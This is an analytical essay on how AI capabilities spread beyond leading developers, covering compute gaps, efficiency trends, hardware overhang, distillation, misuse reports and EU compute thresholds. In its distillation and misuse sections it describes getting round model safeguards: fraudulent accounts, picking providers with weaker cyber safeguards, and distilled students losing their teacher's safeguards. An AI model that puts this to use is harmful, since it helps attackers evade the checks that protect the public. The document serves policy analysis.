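
t = ln k ÷ ln r

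| Smaller builder's compute | Wait at 3× a year | Wait at 10× a year | Wait at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's (k = 10) | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| A hundredth (k = 100) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| A ten-thousandth (k = 10,000) | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

The value of r is disputed, and the three columns cover most of the published range. The wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a builder with a ten-thousandth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a hundredth. Vastly outspending everyone else therefore gives a builder a fairly modest lead in time.

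Cheaper chips further shorten the wait for a builder with a fixed dollar budget. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, the time needed to close a hundredfold gap falls from 4.2 to 3.2 years when training efficiency improves 3× a year, and from 2 to about 1.7 years when it improves 10× a year.

But a smaller builder can match today's best model without catching up with the leader. If both budgets stay fixed and both builders use the same methods, the smaller one reaches that level in two years at 10× a year. It is still two years behind the leader, which always has a hundred times as much effective compute.

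### Growing budgets, secret methods and scale

The leaders' budgets have grown much faster than anyone else's. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020 and that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million in 2023. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year while a smaller builder's stays at a hundredth of the leader's present amount. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, the smaller builder matches the model the leader trains today after 2 years, next year's model 2.6 years after the leader trains it, and the following year's after 3.2 years. If it falls threefold a year, the waits are 4.2, 5.5 and 6.7 years. Dangerous abilities still spread in this case, but with a growing delay. The delay stops growing if the leader's compute does, as it nearly did during one recent year.

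Leaders also keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. A lead in methods has the same effect as a bigger budget. If the leader's private methods are worth five times the compute, a builder with a hundredth of the chips faces an effective gap of 500. If r is 10× a year, that builder waits 2.7 years instead of 2. For the smaller builder, r should therefore be the rate at which the methods available to it improve, which may be lower than the rate inside the leading company. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which their teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers can.

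The formula also ignores scale-dependent improvements, which save less compute in small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated a 20-fold gain per decade for runs of 10^16 FLOP, or about 1.35× a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap takes 15 years to close. This is an extreme case, because nobody could train a dangerous general-purpose model with so little compute, but it means that using a rate measured on large models may badly underestimate the wait for someone who trains small ones.

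For these reasons, the waits in the table look too short for a builder working alone. But a builder who can download or steal the leader's weights doesn't have to wait at all.

### When extra performance stops being worth much

The leader's advantage in compute matters only while extra performance is useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets improved it very little after that. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Some ceilings are technical, because the model has already learned everything it can from its data. Others are practical, as with a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands and doesn't benefit from understanding rare words better. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, further gains in efficiency let everyone else reach it too.

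Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general are heading for something similar, because each extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement. They compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" builder who never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both start at $1,000. Each year, both also get chips that are 1.4 times better value and algorithms that are 2.8 times more efficient. To turn compute into prediction error, they use a published scaling law:

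L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Here L is the error, C is effective compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. The error above 1.7 shrinks for both builders, but faster for the leader, so a gap opens between them at first. The leader soon has little error left to remove, and the gap closes.

With these numbers, the gap in error peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years the leader is spending about $340 million per model, more than 300,000 times as much as the meek builder, and its error is only about 0.09 lower. After twenty years the gap is about 0.01, but the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion per model, about what the world economy produces in a year. Its spending would have to stop growing long before that, and the gap would then close sooner. The timing also depends heavily on the scaling law. An older one, with an exponent of 0.057, moves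 the peak to between nine and ten years.

The practical effect of a 0.09 gap is harder to judge. Only a small share of ordinary text depends on arithmetic, so a model that can't add may have only a slightly higher average error than one that can. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge this. They also say their result describes models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or training on synthetic data, which is a serious limitation because much of the recent progress has come from these methods.

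### The same ability measured two ways

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three original authors, showed that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the small builder eventually catches up. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log C).

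Both builders' effective compute, C, grows exponentially, but at different rates. Log C therefore grows linearly for each builder, faster for one than for the other, so the gap between their scores keeps widening if scores rise with log C. If scores rise with log(log C), the gap settles at a constant size, because taking the second logarithm turns the fixed ratio between the two growth rates into a fixed difference. If scores rise more slowly than log(log C), the gap shrinks toward zero.

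Many abilities can be measured either on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. Tucker and colleagues gave an earlier example of this, a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. On average it completes p ÷ (1 − p) tasks before its first error, which is 99 tasks at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. Someone who wants single answers will hardly notice the difference, but someone who needs a long sequence of correct steps will get about ten times as many before an error from the second system. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a person. This measure has no upper limit, and Fogelson and colleagues find that on such a measure the leader's advantage keeps growing, even though its advantage on any task of fixed length fades.

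Some dangerous capabilities probably have a threshold beyond which a better model adds less harm. In chess, larger computers still beat smartphones, but a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to defeat a human has had enough computing power for years. Similarly, if a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm is already possible. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many builders may eventually reach such thresholds. Other kinds of harm depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on whether the attacker can adapt faster than the defender, and there a more powerful model still gives the attacker an advantage.

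The two accounts therefore differ less than their titles suggest. Capability X spreads in both, but they differ on whether the leader will always have found a Capability Y by then. If it has, governments need to keep watching the few largest developers for new dangers, and those developers have stronger models to use for defence. If it hasn't, new dangers could come from many places, and defenders have no better models than attackers.

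Settling this would require tracking the best model that a fixed training budget can produce each year, using tests that no model has come close to mastering. If the leader's advantage in reliability or in the length of tasks its models can complete shrank, that would support the meek-models argument. If smaller builders stayed the same number of years behind, or fell further back, that would support Pilz and colleagues. The evidence so far is poor. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) were quickly catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. But a model that is cheap to run may have come from a company with a very large training budget. When Gundlach and colleagues used a model's size as a rough stand-in for its training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, but they call this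 result inconclusive.

### Whether cheaper training makes the leaders spend more

A leader can stay ahead by outspending others only if it has a reason to keep spending. In early 2025 many commentators thought that reason was disappearing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, and V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. The commentators argued that if developers needed less compute to train capable models, they would buy fewer chips.

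Epoch AI argued that they would buy more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made the same prediction, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when machines use it more efficiently. Epoch AI considers this a weak argument, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use. The effect depends on how readily AI can replace other things that people spend money on, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, a fall in the price of AI raises its share of total spending. In a standard model, a tenfold fall in price roughly triples spending on AI relative to everything else if the elasticity is 1.5, but cuts it to about a third if the elasticity is 0.5.

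Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers in the United States rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then declined as a share, probably because most people who wanted a computer had one. For AI, spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold during years when algorithms were improving quickly. Epoch AI says this growth contradicts the idea that efficiency reduces spending. It shows that efficiency hasn't prevented a boom in spending, but not that efficiency caused it, since investors may have been responding to what the models could do.

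How much reason the leaders have to scale up also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. DeepSeek's changes to its model's design should also work in much larger training runs, so they give the leaders a reason to scale up, while distillation gives them much less. Even if total spending on compute rises, the leaders may not pull further ahead, because the extra money might go to inference or to many smaller builders. The gap widens only if the leaders' spending on training grows faster than everyone else's.

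The best evidence on who gains may come from AI companies' financial accounts. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure of AI capabilities because it shows whether larger models earn enough to pay for still larger ones. If customers keep paying a high premium for the best model, the rebound argument looks strong and the leaders can afford to stay ahead. AI will have started to follow the path of the personal computer if most customers are content with last year's abilities at a tenth of the price.

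### If a large gain arrives all at once

Builders reach a given capability one after another only if efficiency improves gradually. A sudden large gain could change that, because the chips needed to exploit it would already be in place. People usually call this a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time anyone develops the software.

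Anders Sandberg gives an early version of the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), from a talk he prepared with Carl Shulman. If human-level AI came early, it would need nearly all the hardware its builders could afford, so they could run few copies, and further progress would have to wait for more chips. If a missing idea held it back instead, chips would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the idea. Once they found it, they could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg thought the second case more dangerous, because society would have little warning and whoever was first would be tempted to neglect safety.

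Sandberg's early case now looks less reassuring, because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. If a company trained a model on 10,000 to 100,000 processors and each copy needed ten to run, the same processors could run 1,000 to 10,000 copies as soon as training ended. A company can therefore have a large overhang even if it used all its processors for training.

There can also be an overhang in training. A contributor to *Taboo “compute overhang”*, an online discussion of the term, describes a case in which researchers discover an algorithm good enough for human-level AI before developers have made their training runs as large as they could. This is the kind of overhang that could change which builder reaches a capability first. Suppose Capability X takes 50 times the leader's present effective compute, and a second builder has a hundredth of the leader's chips. If effective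 compute grows 10× a year on fixed budgets, the leader reaches X in 1.7 years and the second builder two years later. Now suppose someone publishes a method that makes training 10,000 times more efficient. Both builders can reach X with the chips they already have, and the two-year gap shrinks to the difference in how quickly they can train a new model. If the second builder discovers the method and keeps it secret, it has 100 times the leader's effective compute, and the danger first appears at a company that regulators may not be watching.

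A smaller jump, such as a tenfold gain, would bring both dates forward by a year but leave the two-year interval unchanged. The interval shrinks only when the jump is bigger than the leader itself needed, which in this example is fiftyfold. No recorded gain in language models comes close to 10,000-fold overnight, and even the Transformer's large saving appeared only as training runs grew.

AI systems that do AI research might produce the same result by making many ordinary improvements in a short time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate this research, software could plausibly improve faster and faster even without more chips. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, how much is lost when many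 researchers work in parallel, and how far today's software is from the physical limit of efficiency.

The main objection is that research also needs compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of this objection, which uses the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7. If research labour and compute were equally important and no easier to substitute for each other than that, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research at most about sixfold with the same number of chips. Epoch AI thinks a value like this would be enough to make the acceleration die out, but it knows of no good estimate for AI research itself.

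## Who can now build a capable model, and what still stops the rest

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a smaller builder coming close to a leading model with much less compute. The final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. At rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, V3's run would have cost about $4 million to $8 million.

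DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training.

### What the price of a final run leaves out

Like the ImageNet costs, these figures cover only the final training run. Before that run, a company experiments at several scales, generates training data and trains models it never releases. It also pays its staff and has to own or reserve chips even for the hours when they sit idle or a job fails.

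Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that goes to final training runs. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had disclosed their total spending on research compute before they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the FLOP used to train each model, the rental price of chips and the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. At OpenAI in 2024, they accounted for 9.6% of about $5 billion.

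If DeepSeek's share was similar, a run costing $4 million to $8 million would imply $20 million to $90 million of research compute, excluding salaries. That is far more than the run itself cost, but a small fraction of what OpenAI spent.

A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many experiments because it already knows which ideas worked, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for Hailuo, its video model. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share drops to about 12%, although Denain and Wu consider this too low because they couldn't remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. The figures cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they don't show how much experimentation a follower avoids.

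### New builders in 2026

A common rule of thumb puts a language model's pre-training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. The active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token. Applying the rule to the figures in *Kimi K2* (2025), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute |
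|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, China) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| A.X K2 (SKT, South Korea) | August 2026 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | July 2026 | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

All three took less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The two Korean models belong to national efforts to build "sovereign" AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. SKT trained A.X K2 from scratch and reports that it is competitive with leading open-weight models, although it used fewer tokens than its predecessor. Solar Open 2 scored 86.8 on a test of Korean office work, up from 3.4 for Solar Open 1, and roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model more than six times its size. Its developers had targeted this kind of work, so the result is weak evidence of how it compares with DeepSeek-V4-Pro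 on other tasks.

Pre-training a model like Solar Open 2 would take about a million chip-hours and cost a modest $1.5 million to $3 million, if the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed, the middle of the range that Denain and Wu assume.

Moonshot AI, which had roughly 300 employees according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, has come closer to the frontier. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number of active parameters at 104 billion. Moonshot claims in *Kimi K3* (2026) that better design, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. The announcement doesn't give a token count, but if Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP, more than three times K2's compute. K3 would then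 have about eight times K2's effective compute, with slightly more of the increase coming from extra compute than from better efficiency.

Moonshot reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, but trailed both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Benchmarks probably overstate K3's ability. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues found that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They note that developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by building training tasks that closely resemble the benchmark. According to *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones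 by seven months on average since 2023.

More companies in more countries can therefore train a capable general-purpose model than could a few years ago. But the new builders still have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, skilled staff and often a government behind them. The leaders have also kept spending, and in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

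### Inventing methods and copying them

A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI points out that any of these narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than it helps the leaders.

A shortage of compute does encourage invention. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company couldn't simply add compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). For K2, Moonshot adapted Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights that helps the model learn more from each token than the usual algorithm does. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less memory. A leading developer may be slower to try such ideas in its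 largest training runs, because a failed run costs it much more.

Leading companies are better placed to find methods whose value only becomes clear at scale. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson and colleagues on how savings depend on compute, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, for which memory was hardly a problem, and its value became obvious only when models grew. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson accepts this up to a point, but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get.

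Leading companies can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. It thinks companies with little compute are more likely to be slower than the leaders at inventing methods than to be much faster.

Copying is more promising, since a follower gets the result without repeating the search for it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1's release. Moonshot based K2's design on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had published.

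But leading companies can also learn from their followers, since they read the same papers and can study any open-weight model. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, according to Fortune, and the coding company Cursor built one of its products with the help of a Kimi model. A follower also needs time to work out which parts of a new method matter and then train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute.

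### How distillation works

Distillation is the technique most likely to help followers more than leaders. The builder writes a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to a strong model (the teacher) and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The builder then throws out the bad answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to produce the rest. In the original form, the student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible word. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide those probabilities, but training on the text alone works well enough.

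Training a student model on worked solutions saves compute because somebody else has already done the search that produced them. Without them, a model learning mathematics by reinforcement learning has to try many wrong approaches before it gets useful feedback.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly on AIME and MATH, two sets of math problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

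| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student nearly matched the teacher on MATH but scored almost a third lower on GPQA. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and the smallest student did only a little better. A small model can apparently learn a well-defined skill, such as solving school mathematics problems, but has less room for broad scientific knowledge.

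Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens. Training a 32B student on them would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 900 chip-hours at a quarter of peak speed, and cost $1,000 to $3,000. But the student was already a capable model before distillation. Alibaba trained the 72B version of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, 4,500 times as many as the distillation uses. Distillation therefore makes the last step very cheap for anyone with a good base model, and such models are available to download.

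Evidence on how well distillation works across a broader range of tasks is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the smaller models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

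Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A company that wants a strong reasoning model probably also has to run reinforcement learning itself, which means building many practice tasks and the software to score them. Leading developers can also limit what followers learn by keeping their best models private.

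### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Leading AI companies ban rivals from using their models this way without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers and names seven companies.

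| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | not named | no count given |

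Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. It alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from resellers, and that MiniMax set up a shell company offering access to American models to collect its users' exchanges.

In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Fable 5, to build K3. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public only two weeks before K3's launch and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Other AI experts objected that the officials had given no evidence and that a model's output isn't copyrighted. China also rejected the accusation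 and said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the article came out.

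Xian's argument counts against the claim about Fable 5 but doesn't apply to Anthropic's own accusations, which began in February and mostly concern its older Opus models. Anthropic can see its own server records, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with the companies it accuses. More importantly for the cost of training, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved. The quantities are still large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as distilling R1 required.

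Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so export controls limit it. That is true of the whole process, including the base model and reinforcement learning, but training on the teacher's answers takes far fewer chips. Even with 100 billion tokens, training a 32B student would take only about 22,000 chip-hours and cost $30,000 to $65,000.

### What stops each kind of builder

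Chips are usually the biggest barrier for states. A government can fund a national project, gather data and recruit researchers, but it can't quickly create a chip industry. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the compute gap much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding its own chip production, though Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad. South Korea's models show that a smaller country with access to chips can make substantial progress.

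A state that lacks a strong model of its own can still use someone else's. Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and which spied on more than 20 organisations or planned to. The group used Claude to research targets, run phishing campaigns and rewrite its malicious software whenever security products detected it.

Well-funded companies such as MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot can pay for a final training run, but they lack compute for experiments. Zhipu's entire research compute over a year cost less than half of what OpenAI spent on final runs alone in 2024. Copying and distillation lower this barrier more directly than any other, because they let a company use the results of other companies' experiments without repeating them.

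Start-ups and academic groups may still find the training run too expensive, but they are often just as short of post-training data and of people who can keep a large run stable, choose the data, and build tasks for reinforcement learning. A start-up with a few million dollars could pay for a run the size of Solar Open 2's, but perhaps only once, which leaves little room for mistakes. Most university groups couldn't afford one and work with much smaller models or downloaded ones.

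In a Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) argues that this barrier will fall a long way. Kembery contrasts a "Big Compute" world, where dangerous models need large and visible data centres, with one in which small models are cheap enough for many more people to build. One example is Microsoft's Phi series, which was trained partly on textbook-style exercises generated by GPT-3.5 and matched the performance of models with about twice as many parameters. Kembery also describes a "slipstream effect", in which better frontier models make small ones cheaper to build, for instance by supplying training data.

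The dissertation cites a forecast by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability will fall about 1,000-fold in five years. On that path, in 2029 someone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for the price of a family car, and a model like Microsoft's Phi-3 for about $83. That is a fall of about 4× a year, which is towards the cautious end of current estimates for training compute alone.

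Kembery doubts some of this because progress may reach an unknown ceiling and better frontier models might make small ones less worth building. The family-car cost figure also covers only a final training run. Phi's performance depended on text from a stronger model, so it may be easier for such models to follow the frontier than to overtake it.

Criminal and terrorist groups face the highest barriers to training a general-purpose model. They would need to recruit rare specialists and rent or buy thousands of chips without attracting attention. Money may be less of a problem, at least for the richest criminal groups, because a few million dollars seems much easier to get than a team of engineers that has to stay secret for a year.

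### Why train a model when you can download one?

Such groups have little reason to train a model from scratch. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open-weight DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o on their tests by December 2024, so nobody has to wait until 2029 and pay the price of a car for a model that good. Kembery makes the same point in a later chapter. A downloaded model can also gain abilities through further training, better prompting and tools. Kembery cites an estimate that these additions can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would, for less than 1% of the original training cost.

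This has already happened on a small scale. In one case, someone trained an existing language model on racist posts and put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before the site removed it.

Running the best open-weight models takes more hardware than a home computer has. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. Renting 64 chips costs about $100 to $200 an hour, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

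The cases that Anthropic reports from December 2025 to August 2026 fit the objection. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude to break into companies and search what they stole. One attacker took a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. A lone political activist also used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims. Because Anthropic was looking for misuse of its own service, it was unlikely to find anyone who had trained their own model. But the cases show that people with modest resources can get substantial help from a model they didn't build.

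Cheaper training probably adds few terrorist or criminal builders of general-purpose models. It helps such groups mainly by adding companies and governments whose models they can download, steal or misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each builder of a dangerous model independently has a 20% chance of publishing its weights. With three builders, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%. With ten, it is about 89%. Each extra builder also adds a set of weights that somebody might steal.

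Builders influence one another's decisions about whether to publish model weights. After DeepSeek published R1's weights, several other Chinese companies released open models, and Baidu gave up its commitment to closed ones. Meta and Alibaba have since shown signs of moving toward closed models. The chance that someone will publish a capable model's weights therefore depends on industry trends and government policy as well as on the number of builders.

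Distillation can also give a student model its teacher's abilities without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. If that is right, a provider can't prevent the transfer just by blocking questions about weapons or hacking, and the care the new builder takes before release matters much more.

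### Specialised models need far less

Builders who want one ability can save much more compute than those who want a general-purpose model. In the R1 results, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored within five points of R1 on the MATH benchmark.

Zhipu appears to have tried something similar for hacking skills. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges. They collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. They had first tried Fable 5 but gave up because its cyber safeguards made the results worse, and they chose the other two models because they thought those had weaker safeguards. If one provider has strict safeguards, distillers may therefore just switch to a competitor.

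Specialised scientific models such as AlphaFold are the main exception to the rule that the largest spenders reach a dangerous capability first. On H800 chips running at a quarter of their peak speed, AlphaFold's final training run of 10^20 FLOP would take about 110 chip-hours and cost a few hundred dollars. Almost anyone could afford that, so who builds a model of this size first depends on factors other than the cost of the final run.

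The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 still needed seven months. They presumably spent that time working out how to do it, since a single training run took so little compute. Someone trying to build a dangerous biological model would face the same problem without a published result to aim for, and would also need suitable data. Structure prediction had a large public archive of protein structures, built up over decades of laboratory work. Data on what makes a pathogen more harmful is scarcer, and cheaper training does not produce more of it.

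The user of a biological model also still has to interpret its output, plan experiments and carry them out in a laboratory. A general-purpose assistant may help more with these steps. In a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 biology research efforts that used Claude. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses. Anthropic doesn't regard them as evidence of an imminent threat, but it says that such users routinely evade its access controls. Evidently, even institutions with their own scientists find a frontier model useful enough to work around those controls.

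## Rules that use training compute to decide which models are assessed

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes time and specialists, and developers release far more models than any regulator could test. Lawmakers therefore need an easy way to choose which few to test. The EU, California and New York all start with the amount of compute used to train a model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

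Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using training compute to decide which models are assessed. More compute generally lowers a model's prediction error, and lower error tends to accompany greater capability. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures do more harm. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a limit on it is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute will normally get a weaker model. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's methods. And because compute costs money, most small developers will stay below the limit.

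A developer can estimate the total before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest two methods. One multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the number of seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The other is to use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Developers may use any method they believe to be accurate within 30%.

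In practice, regulators rely on developers to report their training compute accurately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check reported compute.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" (capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models) and therefore poses systemic risk.

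The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to open-source models too. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but under the Act such arguments are meant to succeed only "exceptionally", and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

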